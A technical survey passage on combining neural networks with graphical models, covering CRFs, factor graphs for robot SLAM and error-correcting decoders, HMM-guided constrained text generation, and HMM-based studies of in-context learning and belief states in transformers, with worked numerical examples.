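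A CRF can also make up for a small network. Baxter trained simple convolutional networks to find a faint circle in artificial, very noisy images, with and without a CRF as the last step. The CRF added only 65 weights, and all versions started with the same values for the weights they shared and saw the same images in the same order. The CRF helped the smallest networks most, and with belief propagation a four-layer network was about as good as the deeper ones. Accuracy improved by about 2%, as in earlier research. The benefit was clearest when training maximised the probability of the correct labelling, and less reliable when it maximised the overlap between the predicted and true regions, as much medical work does. In a harder test with several nested regions, labelling of the background improved, but the results for the objects varied too much to tell whether the CRF helped.

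Baxter concludes that CRFs may be most useful when training data are scarce, as they often are in medicine. The experiments varied the size of the network, not the amount of data, so Baxter is inferring this from the fact that small networks need fewer examples. The inference fits the results for text, where the CRF helped most when the network had only a few thousand labelled sentences to learn from. But the images were all artificial, and there was no comparison with a U-Net or a pretrained network, which a hospital would probably use instead. Baxter also accepts that adding layers is generally a faster way to reach the same accuracy, given enough memory and training data.

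## Robot positioning and error correction: neural networks with factor graphs

A conditional random field for text links each label to the next in a chain. The unknowns in a robot's map, or in a message a phone receives over a noisy radio channel, connect in less regular patterns, which engineers describe with factor graphs. In both fields, a neural network now often supplies or adjusts the numbers, and many of the strongest systems still use the graph to combine them.

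### Passing messages on a factor graph

A factor graph represents a model as a product of functions, called factors, with edges joining each factor to the variables it depends on. Kschischang, Frey and Loeliger gave the standard account in 2001, along with the sum-product algorithm, also called belief propagation, which computes each variable's probabilities by passing messages along the edges.

Suppose a sender transmits three bits, A, B and C, and chooses C so that the number of 1s is even. The receiver estimates from the noisy signal alone that A is 1 with probability 0.1, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.6. The graph has a factor for each received signal and a parity factor that equals 1 if the number of 1s is even and 0 otherwise.

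The message from a variable to a factor is the product of the messages from the variable's other factors. The message from a factor to a variable is the factor's function times the messages from its other variables, summed over those variables' values. Here the signals for A and B pass unchanged to the parity check. C must be 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, so the message to C is 0.26 for a 1 and 0.74 for a 0. Multiplying by C's own signal gives 0.6 × 0.26 = 0.156 for a 1 and 0.4 × 0.74 = 0.296 for a 0. The probability that C is 1 falls from 0.6 to 0.156/(0.156 + 0.296), or about 0.35, so the receiver corrects C to 0.

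On a factor graph without loops, sum-product message passing gives exact probabilities after one sweep in each direction. The forward recursion for hidden Markov models is one of these two sweeps on a chain.

Each message leaves out whatever arrived along the same edge, which stops evidence from returning directly to its source. If the graph has a loop, the evidence can return by another route. For example, three yes/no variables might form a triangle, with factors that force them all to be equal and one observation that gives the first a 0.6 probability of being true. All three should end up at 0.6, but the evidence travels round the triangle in both directions and is counted again each time it returns. The first variable reaches 0.77 after one lap and 0.88 after two, and it keeps climbing towards 1.

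Exact inference on graphs with loops can be impractically slow, so engineers often use belief propagation to approximate the answers. *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (2013, first published 1999) compared its results with exact answers on several networks. The approximations were surprisingly accurate when the algorithm's messages settled, even with many small loops. Sometimes the messages oscillated, and the results then bore little relation to the correct answers. A program can usually detect this after a few rounds and switch to another method.

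### A robot's position as a least-squares problem

A robot in an unfamiliar building has to make a map and find its position on it at the same time. Hugh Durrant-Whyte and John Leonard named this problem simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) in 1995, according to the *SLAM Handbook* by Carlone, Kim and colleagues. In a factor graph for this problem, the variables are the robot's positions at successive moments, the positions of landmarks and sometimes the settings of its sensors. The 2016 survey *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* shows the usual factors: one for each movement recorded by the wheels or other motion sensors, one for each camera sighting of a landmark, one for each return to a place the robot has seen before, and priors for anything known in advance.

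In one dimension, suppose a robot drives down a corridor from a known starting point. Its wheel sensors measure 1.0 m, with a typical error of 0.1 m. A neural network that detects a door at a known place puts the robot at 1.3 m, with a typical error of 0.2 m. If the errors are Gaussian, each measurement adds a bell-curve factor, such as e^(−(x − 1.0)²/(2 × 0.1²)) for the wheels. The most probable position maximises the product of the two factors, and taking logarithms turns this into minimising a sum of squares:

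(x − 1.0)²/0.1² + (x − 1.3)²/0.2²

The solution is an average that weights each measurement by 1 over its squared error. The weights are 100 and 25, so the estimate is (100 × 1.0 + 25 × 1.3)/125 = 1.06 m, with an error of 1/√125, or about 0.09 m.

If the network wrongly reports an error of 0.05 m, its weight rises to 400 and the estimate moves to (100 × 1.0 + 400 × 1.3)/500 = 1.24 m. The calculated error of the estimate also halves to 0.045 m, even though the estimate is now worse. A system that uses a neural network as a sensor therefore needs good estimates of the network's error as well as good measurements.

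The program can easily add new data because it keeps the estimate of 1.06 m and its total weight of 125. If a third sensor measures 1.1 m with an error of 0.1 m, the new estimate is (125 × 1.06 + 100 × 1.1)/225, or about 1.08 m.

When the graph includes several positions, it can also correct earlier ones. Suppose the wheels measure two steps of 1.0 m each, and a detector then measures the robot's distance from the start as 2.3 m, all with errors of 0.1 m. The least-squares solution spreads the 0.3 m disagreement evenly across the three measurements, moving the robot's current position to 2.2 m and its earlier one to 1.1 m, though no sensor has measured the earlier position again.

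Robots turn, and cameras project a three-dimensional world onto a flat image, so the equations are nonlinear. The solver starts from a guess, replaces the equations with straight-line approximations, solves those and repeats. *Factor Graph Accelerator for LiDAR-Inertial Odometry* (2022) notes that a new measurement usually affects only a small part of the graph, so the program can re-solve only that part. Dellaert and Kaess (2017), in *Factor Graphs for Robot Perception*, describe iSAM, a family of algorithms that reuse earlier calculations in this way. In a keynote, Dellaert and Kaess mention uses ranging from mapping aircraft carriers to experiments on the International Space Station.

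Message passing can solve the same problem. *FutureMapping 2* (2019) applies belief propagation with Gaussian messages to a simulated robot as its graph grows. It also uses robust factors, which limit the influence of badly wrong measurements, such as a sighting matched to the wrong landmark. Yair Weiss and William Freeman proved in 2001 that when Gaussian belief propagation settles on a graph with loops, its estimates are exact, but the uncertainties it assigns to them generally are not.

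Factor graphs make it easy to combine different sensors. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts them with the older pose graph, in which the only unknowns are robot positions and every measurement has to be expressed as a relation between two of them. A factor graph can also include an unknown sensor bias as a variable. *Factor Graph-Based Active SLAM for Spacecraft Proximity Operations* (2025) uses one for a spacecraft manoeuvring close to another object, with one kind of factor for its motion and another for landmarks in its camera images.

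### Training through the optimiser

A neural network can learn how accurate its own measurements are if its training includes the least-squares step. Suppose a tape measure shows that the robot with the overconfident detector was really at 1.05 m, so the estimate of 1.24 m was 19 cm off. If the network had predicted an error of 0.06 m instead of 0.05 m, the estimate would have been 1.22 m. Because the estimate changes smoothly with the predicted error, backpropagation through the least-squares formula can use the 19 cm mistake to adjust the network's weights so that it predicts a larger error for similar readings. Nobody has to label each reading with its true error.

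In Zachary Teed and Jia Deng's DROID-SLAM (2021), a neural network predicts where the point shown by a pixel in one video frame will appear in another, and gives the prediction a weight. An optimiser then adjusts the camera positions and the depth of every pixel to fit all the weighted predictions, a calculation called dense bundle adjustment. The network uses the result to revise its predictions, and the cycle repeats.

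*VGGT-SLAM 2.0* (Maggio and Carlone, 2026) lists results for DROID-SLAM and other systems on nine indoor videos from the TUM RGB-D benchmark. The error is the typical distance between the estimated and true camera paths after aligning them. With known lens settings, DROID-SLAM averaged 3.8 cm, against 23.3 cm and 37.5 cm for two earlier learned systems, DeepFactors and DeepV2D. ORB-SLAM3, which matches hand-designed image features, had errors of 1.7 cm and 0.9 cm on two of the videos, about as good as DROID-SLAM's 1.8 cm and 1.2 cm, but failed completely on five others. On these videos, the learned measurements mainly made the system more reliable and hardly changed its best-case accuracy.

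### Networks that estimate geometry directly

Some newer networks skip the optimiser. VGGT (2025), a transformer, estimates the camera positions, the lens settings and the depth of every pixel from a set of images in one pass. Its memory use limits it to about 60 images on a 24 GB graphics card, but a robot may record thousands.

VGGT-SLAM therefore cuts the video into short stretches, runs VGGT on each to make a partial map, and joins the maps with a factor graph. A single camera can't tell a small room nearby from a large one further away, so each partial map has its own scale. *HyVGGT-VO* (2026) notes that keeping the scale consistent is hard when the network's estimates contain errors. The first version of VGGT-SLAM could adjust the maps in 15 ways at each join, including by distorting them. Maps could warp badly, and the method failed when the camera saw only a flat wall or floor.

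Neighbouring partial maps share an image, and Maggio and Carlone's second version, unlike the first, requires the camera that took it to have the same position, direction and lens in both maps. The program then only has to work out the maps' relative scale. The average error on the TUM videos fell from 5.3 cm to 4.1 cm. For a stretch of 16 images, VGGT took 1,248 milliseconds and the graph optimisation took 8, so removing the graph would save almost no time.

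The graph is also vulnerable to false information. When the robot recognises a place it has visited before, the program can correct the whole loop in between, but in an office with rows of similar cubicles, false matches made the map diverge. Maggio and Carlone found that one of VGGT's attention layers shows whether two images overlap. Rejecting pairs that failed this test left four matches in the office, all correct. The test can't help when VGGT fails, as it did on images of a plain white wall.

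*F²SLAM* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of network. DROID-SLAM's network tracks the camera from frame to frame, and a newer network processes a longer stretch of video and separately predicts where each pixel moves. The program merges the two predictions with the same weighted average as in the corridor example. Because the newer network's confidence figures are on a different scale, the program rescales them to average a quarter of the older network's weights indoors. This gives the newer network a 20% share, so a three-pixel disagreement moves the target by about 0.6 of a pixel.

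The program also discards predictions that disagree too much with its current estimate of the scene. When Xu and colleagues removed this check, the average error on Replica, a set of images rendered from scanned rooms, rose from 0.23 cm to 58 cm. A few overconfident measurements can ruin a least-squares solution, because the method squares each disagreement.

Their comparison includes two systems without a factor-graph optimiser. LingBot-Map processes video as a stream, and SLAM-Former does the whole job in a single transformer. The figures are average errors in centimetres, with unknown lens settings:

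| System | Optimiser | TUM RGB-D | 7-Scenes | Replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID-SLAM | yes | 16.3 | 7.8 | – |
| VGGT-SLAM 2.0 | yes | 4.1 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| F²SLAM | yes | 2.7 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| LingBot-Map | no | 4.4 | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| SLAM-Former | no | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

The optimiser helps most on Replica, where the images are clean and the older tracking network with an optimiser already gets within 0.27 cm. SLAM-Former wins on 7-Scenes, another set of indoor videos, but nearly all of its lead comes from one scene, "pumpkin", where its error is 6.6 cm and F²SLAM's is 14.3 cm. On the other six scenes, both average 3.7 cm. Xu and colleagues ran most of the rival systems themselves, and developers tend to know how to get the best out of their own system, so small differences don't mean much.

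Without the newer network, their system had an error of 3.8 cm on the TUM videos, about the same as SLAM-Former's. So a 2021 network with an optimiser that also estimated the lens settings roughly matched a much newer transformer that had no such optimiser. Adding the newer network cut the error by 30%.

Treating the lens settings as unknowns sometimes worked better than supplying the true ones. On KITTI, a set of long driving videos, F²SLAM's average error was 65.2 m with the true settings and 30.8 m when it estimated them. Xu and colleagues suggest that the newer network's predictions don't fit the true lens exactly, and that adjusting the settings compensates for the mismatch, which would otherwise distort the camera path. If so, the estimated settings partly correct for the network's errors and may not describe the real lens.

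Older methods are still ahead on long drives. *VGGT-SLAM++* (2026), which also joins VGGT's partial maps with an optimiser, has an average KITTI error of 64.9 m in the same comparison. LDSO, a 2018 system that uses no neural network, averages 22.4 m. LDSO has the advantage of being given the lens settings. It also recognises places it has passed before and corrects the route between them, which F²SLAM can't yet do.

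### Neural belief propagation

Radio links, disk drives and other systems protect data by adding bits that satisfy parity checks, like the third bit in the example above. A (63,36) code sends 63 bits to carry 36 bits of data. The factor graph of such a code, called a Tanner graph, has a node for every bit and every check. Robert Gallager's low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, from the early 1960s, involve each bit in only a few checks. On long codes of this kind, belief propagation almost reaches the theoretical limit on how much data a noisy channel can carry. It does much worse on short codes with dense checks, such as the BCH family, because their graphs contain many short loops.

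*Learning to Decode Linear Codes Using Deep Learning* (Nachmani, Be'ery and Burshtein, 2016) treats the decoder as a neural network. Each round of message passing becomes two layers, each with one unit per edge of the graph, and each message gets a weight that training can adjust. If every weight is 1, the network performs ordinary belief propagation.

The weights can reduce the double counting that loops cause. In the triangle example, halving every incoming message shrinks the evidence to an eighth each time it goes around the loop. The first variable then settles at 0.63 and the other two at 0.59, close to the correct value of 0.6 for all three, instead of climbing towards 1. In a real code, training can find a separate weight for each edge. Nachmani, Marciano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Methods for Improved Decoding of Linear Codes*, expect training to weaken messages from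 checks with many short loops around them.

With five rounds of message passing, their decoder gained up to 1.5 decibels over plain belief propagation on the (63,36) BCH code, so a transmitter could achieve the same error rate with about 30% less power. When they rewrote the checks to have fewer short loops, plain belief propagation improved and the gain shrank to 1.0 decibel. On a (63,45) code, the gain shrank from 1.3 to 0.6 decibels. These results fit the idea that the weights mostly compensate for loops.

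The graph also makes training much easier. A (63,36) code has about 69 billion valid messages, but the learned decoder keeps a symmetry of belief propagation that makes its error rate the same for all of them. So Nachmani and colleagues could train it entirely on noisy copies of a message of 63 zeros. One variant learns only a single number, which controls how much of the previous round's message to keep, yet it gained about as much as some decoders that learn a weight for each edge.

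The gain is smaller against a stronger classical decoder. One method runs several belief propagation decoders, or branches, in parallel on shuffled versions of the received bits and picks the most likely result. Using the neural decoder inside this method gained 0.6 decibels with a single branch. The gain dropped to 0.2 decibels with more branches, because with enough of them the classical method is already close to the best possible decoder.

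### Learned messages along the code's graph

A factor graph neural network replaces the sum-product formulas with small neural networks. It still passes messages between variables and factors, but a neural network computes each message as a list of numbers. Zhen Zhang, Fan Wu and Wee Sun Lee introduced the name in 2020 and showed that such a network can reproduce a form of belief propagation with the right weights.

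Transformer decoders for error-correcting codes have moved towards this design. The first, ECCT (2022), used the code's structure only to limit which inputs could attend to each other. *CrossMPT* (2024) keeps separate lists for the bits and the checks and lets them exchange information in turn, as the sum-product algorithm does. Gusev, Aleksandrov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Mamba-Based Message-Passing Neural Decoder for Error-Correcting Codes*, compute messages only along the edges of the graph, and add Mamba layers, which carry information along the whole sequence. They compared these decoders, each with about 1.2 million weights, with 50 rounds of belief propagation. The table converts their results to wrong bits per billion, with a signal energy per data bit about four times the noise level (6 decibels):

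| Code | Belief propagation | ECCT | CrossMPT | Gusev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar (128,86) | 940,000 | 3,900 | 240 | 110 |
| LDPC (49,24) | 8,100 | 11,000 | 1,900 | 1,100 |
| LDPC (121,60) | 1,700 | 2,800 | 380 | 260 |
| LDPC (121,80) | 43 | 88 | 13 | 13 |

On the LDPC codes, ECCT makes more errors than belief propagation, which has no trained weights, while the decoders that follow the graph more closely make fewer. This pattern holds for every LDPC code in the table, but the three networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of following the graph. The large gap on the polar code overstates what neural decoders add in practice, because engineers normally decode polar codes with algorithms designed for them, not with plain belief propagation.

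Classical belief propagation compares better with neural decoders on longer codes. Gusev and colleagues tested four LDPC codes of 384 to 1,056 bits, including ones from the Wi-Fi and WiMAX standards. Their neural decoder beat 50 rounds of belief propagation on one code and fell a little short on the other three. On the longest code, belief propagation reached an error floor, where its error rate stopped falling as the signal got stronger, while the neural decoder's error rate kept falling. CrossMPT did worse than five rounds of belief propagation on two of the four codes.

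Neural decoders can also perform unexpectedly badly in some conditions. *Transformer-Based Decoding in Concatenated Coding Schemes Under Synchronization Errors* (2025) studies channels that insert, delete and flip bits. On a (96,48) LDPC code, ECCT beat belief propagation in most settings. But with one type of inner code (a second layer of protection), its performance deteriorated when insertions and deletions became extremely rare.

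Belief propagation can decode a new LDPC code as soon as it has the code's graph, but Gusev and colleagues' network must be retrained because it learns separate numbers for each bit and check. The graph does reduce the network's memory needs. An attention layer compares every pair of inputs, so doubling the length of the code roughly quadruples the memory for those comparisons, while the memory for messages along the graph's edges grows only with the number of edges. On the WiMAX code, the network used two thirds as much memory in training as CrossMPT. Gusev and colleagues also measured memory use on 5G codes of up to 9,984 bits, but not error rates, so it is still unknown how well the decoder corrects errors at those lengths.

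## Language model experiments: hidden Markov models as guides and test cases

Large language models have replaced hidden Markov models (HMMs) in most work with text, but researchers still use the two together. Some use an HMM to steer a language model towards text that meets a requirement, because the HMM can calculate how likely the rest of the text is to meet it, which is impractical for the language model. Others use HMMs to generate artificial sequences for testing transformers, because they can calculate the best possible prediction for each sequence.

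### Looking ahead for a required word

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probabilities for each token depend on all the text before it. Suppose the text must contain the word "cold". By Bayes' theorem, the right probability for the next token is proportional to

P(next token | text so far) × P("cold" appears by the end | text so far and next token)

The language model supplies the first factor, and the second is a sum over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens to go, there are about 10^94 continuations, and the sum can't be simplified because the network's output depends on every earlier token. In an HMM, the future depends on the past only through the current hidden state, so a program can merge all the continuations that pass through the same state.

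In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) use this property in a method called Ctrl-G. They train an HMM to imitate the language model, using text sampled from it. They then write the requirement as a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the text token by token and moves between a few states. For the phrase "gets cold", the states are "nothing matched yet", "just read 'gets'" and "phrase complete". At each step, the program uses the HMM and the automaton to estimate the second factor, and multiplies the language model's probabilities by it. The automaton is symbolic AI, so the method combines all three traditions.

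The program calculates the lookahead backwards from the end of the text. In an invented example, the HMM has a "weather" state, in which a word is "cold" with probability 0.2, and an "other" state, in which the probability is 0.01. The next state is "weather" with probability 0.8 after "weather" and 0.1 after "other". With one word left, the chance of "cold" is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.162 from the weather state and 0.029 from the other. With two words left, the chance from the weather state is

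0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.162) + 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.029) = 0.27

and the chance from the other state is 0.07. The program needs to calculate these numbers only once, because they don't depend on the earlier text.

Suppose the text so far is "It was a", with three words to go, and the language model gives "long" a probability of 0.6 and "snowy" 0.4. The HMM's probability for the weather state is 0.2 after "long" and 0.9 after "snowy", so the chance that "cold" appears in the last two words is 0.11 after "long" and 0.25 after "snowy". Multiplying these chances by the language model's probabilities gives 0.066 for "long" and 0.10 for "snowy". After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the probability of "snowy" rises from 0.4 to about 0.6. If only one word remains and "cold" still hasn't appeared, every other word gets a probability of zero, so the finished text always contains "cold".

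Simpler software only blocks tokens that would make the requirement impossible to meet. This also guarantees that the output meets the requirement, but it leaves the other probabilities unchanged and so doesn't steer the earlier text toward the required words. When Zhang and colleagues required a sentence ending in "in the park", a program of this kind produced "an heavily secured.in the park", while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

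### Success, fluency and cost

One standard test is to write a sentence using three to five given words, such as "car", "snow" and "drive". With GPT-2 large, a 2019 language model, Ctrl-G used all the words every time. A method that searches for suitable sentences did so 98.8% of the time, and one that trains a neural classifier to predict success, 47.0%. An earlier HMM method also used all the words every time, but its sentences were less similar to human-written ones, scoring 29.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap, against 31.5 for Ctrl-G.

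Zhang and colleagues then tried story editing on 800 examples, where the program had to continue a passage or fill a gap in it. Most examples required certain phrases, a certain length or both. Three people rated each text from 1 to 5 without knowing the requirements. Ctrl-G guided TULU 2, a model with 7 billion parameters:

| System | Continuing: quality | Continuing: requirements met | Filling a gap: quality | Filling a gap: requirements met |
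|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU 2, prompt only | 3.83 | 23% | 2.71 | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.38 | 43% | 2.27 | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57% | 3.44 | 36% |
| Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100% | 3.67 | 100% |

Guidance did not noticeably harm the writing, though GPT-4 wrote better continuations. The comparison of success rates overstates Ctrl-G's advantage. For each example, the researchers drew 128 outputs from every system and kept the most probable one, even if it broke the requirements. A developer could instead have used a simple program to check for phrases and count words, then kept an output that met the requirements. The gap is probably smaller now because current language models follow instructions much better than GPT-4 did, but Ctrl-G still has the advantage of guaranteeing that its output meets the requirements.

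That guarantee takes a lot of computation. The HMM had 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters, more than a quarter as many as the language model, and Zhang and colleagues trained it on 5 million samples. Generation time grows in proportion to the text's length, the number of links in the automaton and the square of the number of hidden states, so complicated requirements are slow to enforce. But a new requirement needs only a new automaton and no further training.

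### Guides that use context and meaning

An HMM is a crude imitation of a language model. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" should make "season" and "game" less likely as the next word, but it barely changes a standard HMM's predictions.

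To fix this, they have the language model summarise the past and the HMM predict the future. A small added layer converts the language model's internal numbers into probabilities for the HMM's hidden states, much as the network in a hybrid speech recogniser gives state probabilities for each frame. The transition and emission tables stay the same for every text, so the program can still calculate the lookahead in advance. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, fell by 10% to 15% over whole continuations and by 60% for the next token. The new guide met every word requirement and added 14% to the generation time.

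Some requirements, such as politeness, are hard to write as an automaton. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, use a classifier that gives every token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights together. If "idiot" has a weight of 0.1 and every other word has a weight of 1, any text with one "idiot" scores 0.1. Because the score is a product over tokens, the HMM can average it exactly over all continuations. The method adapted a model to imitate 76 fictional or personal characters in about three seconds each, and added about 10% to generation time. Multiplying weights ignores word order and context, so "idiot" lowers the score even in "don't call anyone an idiot". Weng and colleagues accept that real attributes don't split perfectly into separate words, but report that their method still outperformed guides with neural classifiers.

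*Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) applies Ctrl-G to training. Reinforcement learning rewards a language model for correct solutions, so it can strengthen only the kinds of reasoning the model tries. The researchers used an HMM to make the model include phrases such as "working backwards" or "try a small example" in its attempts at maths problems. Because they knew the exact probability of each guided attempt, they could correct for the guidance by giving unnatural attempts less weight.

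The average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 54.9 to 56.3 for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 32.6 to 33.9 for one with 1.7 billion. These gains are small, and the reported scores are the best from any stage of training, which makes chance improvements more likely. The correction also needed tuning. For the smaller model, applying it in full gave 32.5, slightly below ordinary training, and leaving it out gave 31.8. The most heavily forced attempts contained gibberish, and without the correction the model learned as much from them as from the good ones.

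Most of this work comes from overlapping groups of researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, so there is little independent evidence about how well HMM guides work.

### Probabilistic circuits

An HMM belongs to a wider family of models called probabilistic circuits. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, describes these circuits as a kind of hybrid between graphical models and neural networks. A circuit represents a full joint distribution, as a graphical model does, but computing an answer takes one or a few passes through a network.

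Its input units give the probabilities of individual variables, its product units multiply, and its sum units take weighted averages. The inputs to a product unit must involve different variables (decomposability), and the inputs to a sum unit must involve the same ones (smoothness). *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) notes that together these properties let a program sum over any set of variables in a single pass.

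The model of "May" from the introduction makes a small circuit, with a product unit for the month, a product unit for the person and a sum unit that weights them by 0.7 and 0.3. To find the probability that "in" comes before "May", whatever comes after it, the program sets the inputs for the next item to 1:

0.7 × 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.295

This matches the counts, in which "in" came before 295 of the 1,000 occurrences. A neural network trained only to label "May" can't answer this question. Peharz points out that such a network learns the probability of the label given the clues, but not how the clues relate to one another.

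The restrictions that make circuits fast also limit what they can represent compactly. Yidou-Weng and colleagues call circuits fundamentally less expressive than neural language models, so researchers mostly use the two together. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds a circuit to a language model that fills in many words at once and scores each position separately. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are both likely, such a model might write "New Angeles". Multiplying its scores by those of a circuit that scores the words jointly can discourage such mixtures, as a conditional random field does for labels.

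### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody trained it specifically for this task. This ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that a model acquires it by learning to continue documents. In their theory, each document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual form of a short biography, and the concept sets the transition table of an HMM. To predict the next word well, the model must infer the concept from the words so far. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, so the same skill identifies the task:

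P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Suppose there are two equally likely concepts, "nationality" and "occupation", and each example is five times as probable under "nationality". After three examples the odds are 125 to 1 for "nationality". But a prompt can jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a biography rarely does, and such jumps might be more probable under the wrong concept. If each jump is at most 3 times as probable under "occupation", the odds for "nationality" still grow by a factor of at least 5/3 per example. If it could be 6 times as probable, the odds may not grow. Xie and colleagues prove that, given enough examples, predictions become the best possible when the evidence in each example outweighs this mismatch between prompts and training documents. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution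 perfectly and that the prompt's concept was part of it.

They tested the theory on GINC, an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50, a 4-layer transformer gave the right answer 60% of the time, a 12-layer one 81% and a 16-layer one 85%. The two larger transformers predicted held-out documents equally well, so this usual measure of training does not explain their difference in in-context learning.

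In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one concept, and also when the researchers replaced the concepts with random transitions. The theory predicts both failures. In-context learning also failed on prompts from five new concepts. This is a more serious limit if the theory is meant to explain large models, because people often give them unusual tasks. It is hard to check whether a task already appeared in real training data, which was one reason for building an artificial dataset.

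An LSTM scored 96% on the same test with about a quarter as many parameters as the largest transformer. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well on this test because they resemble HMMs. Large transformers beat LSTMs on real text, so rankings on HMM data are a poor guide to which architecture suits language.

*Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) also assumes that training text comes from a mixture of HMMs, but explains in-context learning as kernel regression, which averages the answers in the examples, giving more weight to those whose examples resemble the question. This account and the Bayesian one can both be right, since Bayes' theorem specifies the best answer and kernel regression is one way to approximate it. A transformer's success on this kind of data therefore doesn't show which calculation it performs.

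### Belief states inside a transformer

In the speech example, dividing the forward recursion's final values by their sum gives probabilities of 0.10 for silence and 0.90 for "s". These probabilities are called the belief state, and they contain all the information from past observations that helps to predict future ones. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for belief states inside transformers they had trained only to predict the next token of HMM sequences.

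With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner means certainty about one state. For one HMM, the belief states an ideal predictor would reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer for every possible input, and used linear regression to predict the three probabilities from them. The predicted points reproduced the fractal. The match improved during training, and when the researchers fitted the regression to only 20% of inputs, it held on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the predicted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary data.

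Another HMM repeatedly produces two random bits and then their exclusive-or. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor must remember it to get the third right. The transformer kept this kind of information. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and differences in next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The belief-state information was spread across layers, and the researchers could recover it only by combining all of them.

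Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these belief states to make its predictions. A transformer built by hand can solve the exclusive-or task without representing belief states linearly. The task therefore does not require this representation, though training tends to produce it.

### Language models that predict HMM sequences

Xie's and Shai's groups trained small networks on HMM data. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025), Dai, Gao and colleagues instead gave HMM sequences to existing language models from the Qwen and Llama families, with no further training. They used 234 HMMs with 2 to 64 states and generated 4,096 sequences of 2,048 symbols from each.

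With enough symbols in the prompt, the models were often nearly as accurate as a predictor that knew the true tables. They also did better than Baum–Welch, the standard algorithm for learning an HMM's tables from data, in the settings the paper compares. They struggled when the sequences were very random or when the hidden state changed slowly. In the speech example, the influence of the starting state halves with every step. In the slowest HMMs that Dai and colleagues tested, halving takes about 69 steps, so useful evidence can lie far back in the sequence.

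The experiments also covered real animal behaviour. In one, mice turned a wheel towards a picture on the left or right. With more than 1,000 earlier trials in the prompt, the language model predicted 86.2% of choices, against 82.2% for an HMM that neuroscientists had designed. In another, rats had to learn from rewards that kept changing. Longer prompts barely helped there, and the language model did much worse than a specialised model. Even for the mice, the HMM has an advantage, because its hidden states correspond to the different strategies that the neuroscientists want to study, whereas the language model provides only predictions.

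Accurate predictions don't show that a language model tracks belief states. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models with several known algorithms on 75 HMMs, each with four hidden states. No algorithm matched the models in every case, but some of the closest were finite-window methods, which predict from only the last few symbols. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a belief state calculated from a limited window gets steadily closer to the true one as the window grows, which explains why these methods can work.

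The 2026 study then used linear regression to recover the true belief state from Qwen3-1.7B's internal numbers, which worked almost perfectly from the second layer onwards. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers ran it on two different sequences, copied its internal numbers from one run into the other, and checked whether the prediction changed to match. On an HMM with slow changes and noisy symbols, copying the first three layers' numbers did not have this effect, even though the belief state could already be recovered there. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted poorly, the belief state could be recovered, but copying did not make the prediction match at any layer tested.

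Copying worked in later layers of Qwen, and the finite-window representation had the strongest effect of the practical algorithms tested. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn something close to a finite-window approximation rather than optimal step-by-step inference. This is the strongest evidence against reading Shai and colleagues' result as proof that transformers update beliefs by Bayes' theorem. The conclusion is consistent with the 2025 finding of near-optimal accuracy, because a short window is enough for good predictions when the hidden state changes quickly.

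### From artificial sequences to real text

Language is far more complicated than the HMM data used in these experiments. Shai and colleagues used HMMs with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. They point out that an HMM can generate any collection of token sequences if it has infinitely many hidden states and its rules can change over time. But the main advantage of HMM data is that researchers can calculate the right answer, and Shai and colleagues concede that this becomes impractical for large HMMs.

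They also accept that a belief state for natural language would need more numbers than a transformer's layers hold, so a language model would have to compress it. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studies one possible way to do this, in which the network represents each part of the hidden structure separately. Ten independent processes with three states each have 59,049 joint states, but a network that tracks each process on its own needs only 20 numbers. This loses no information only if the processes are independent. Researchers can ensure that in artificial data, but it is hard to establish for language.

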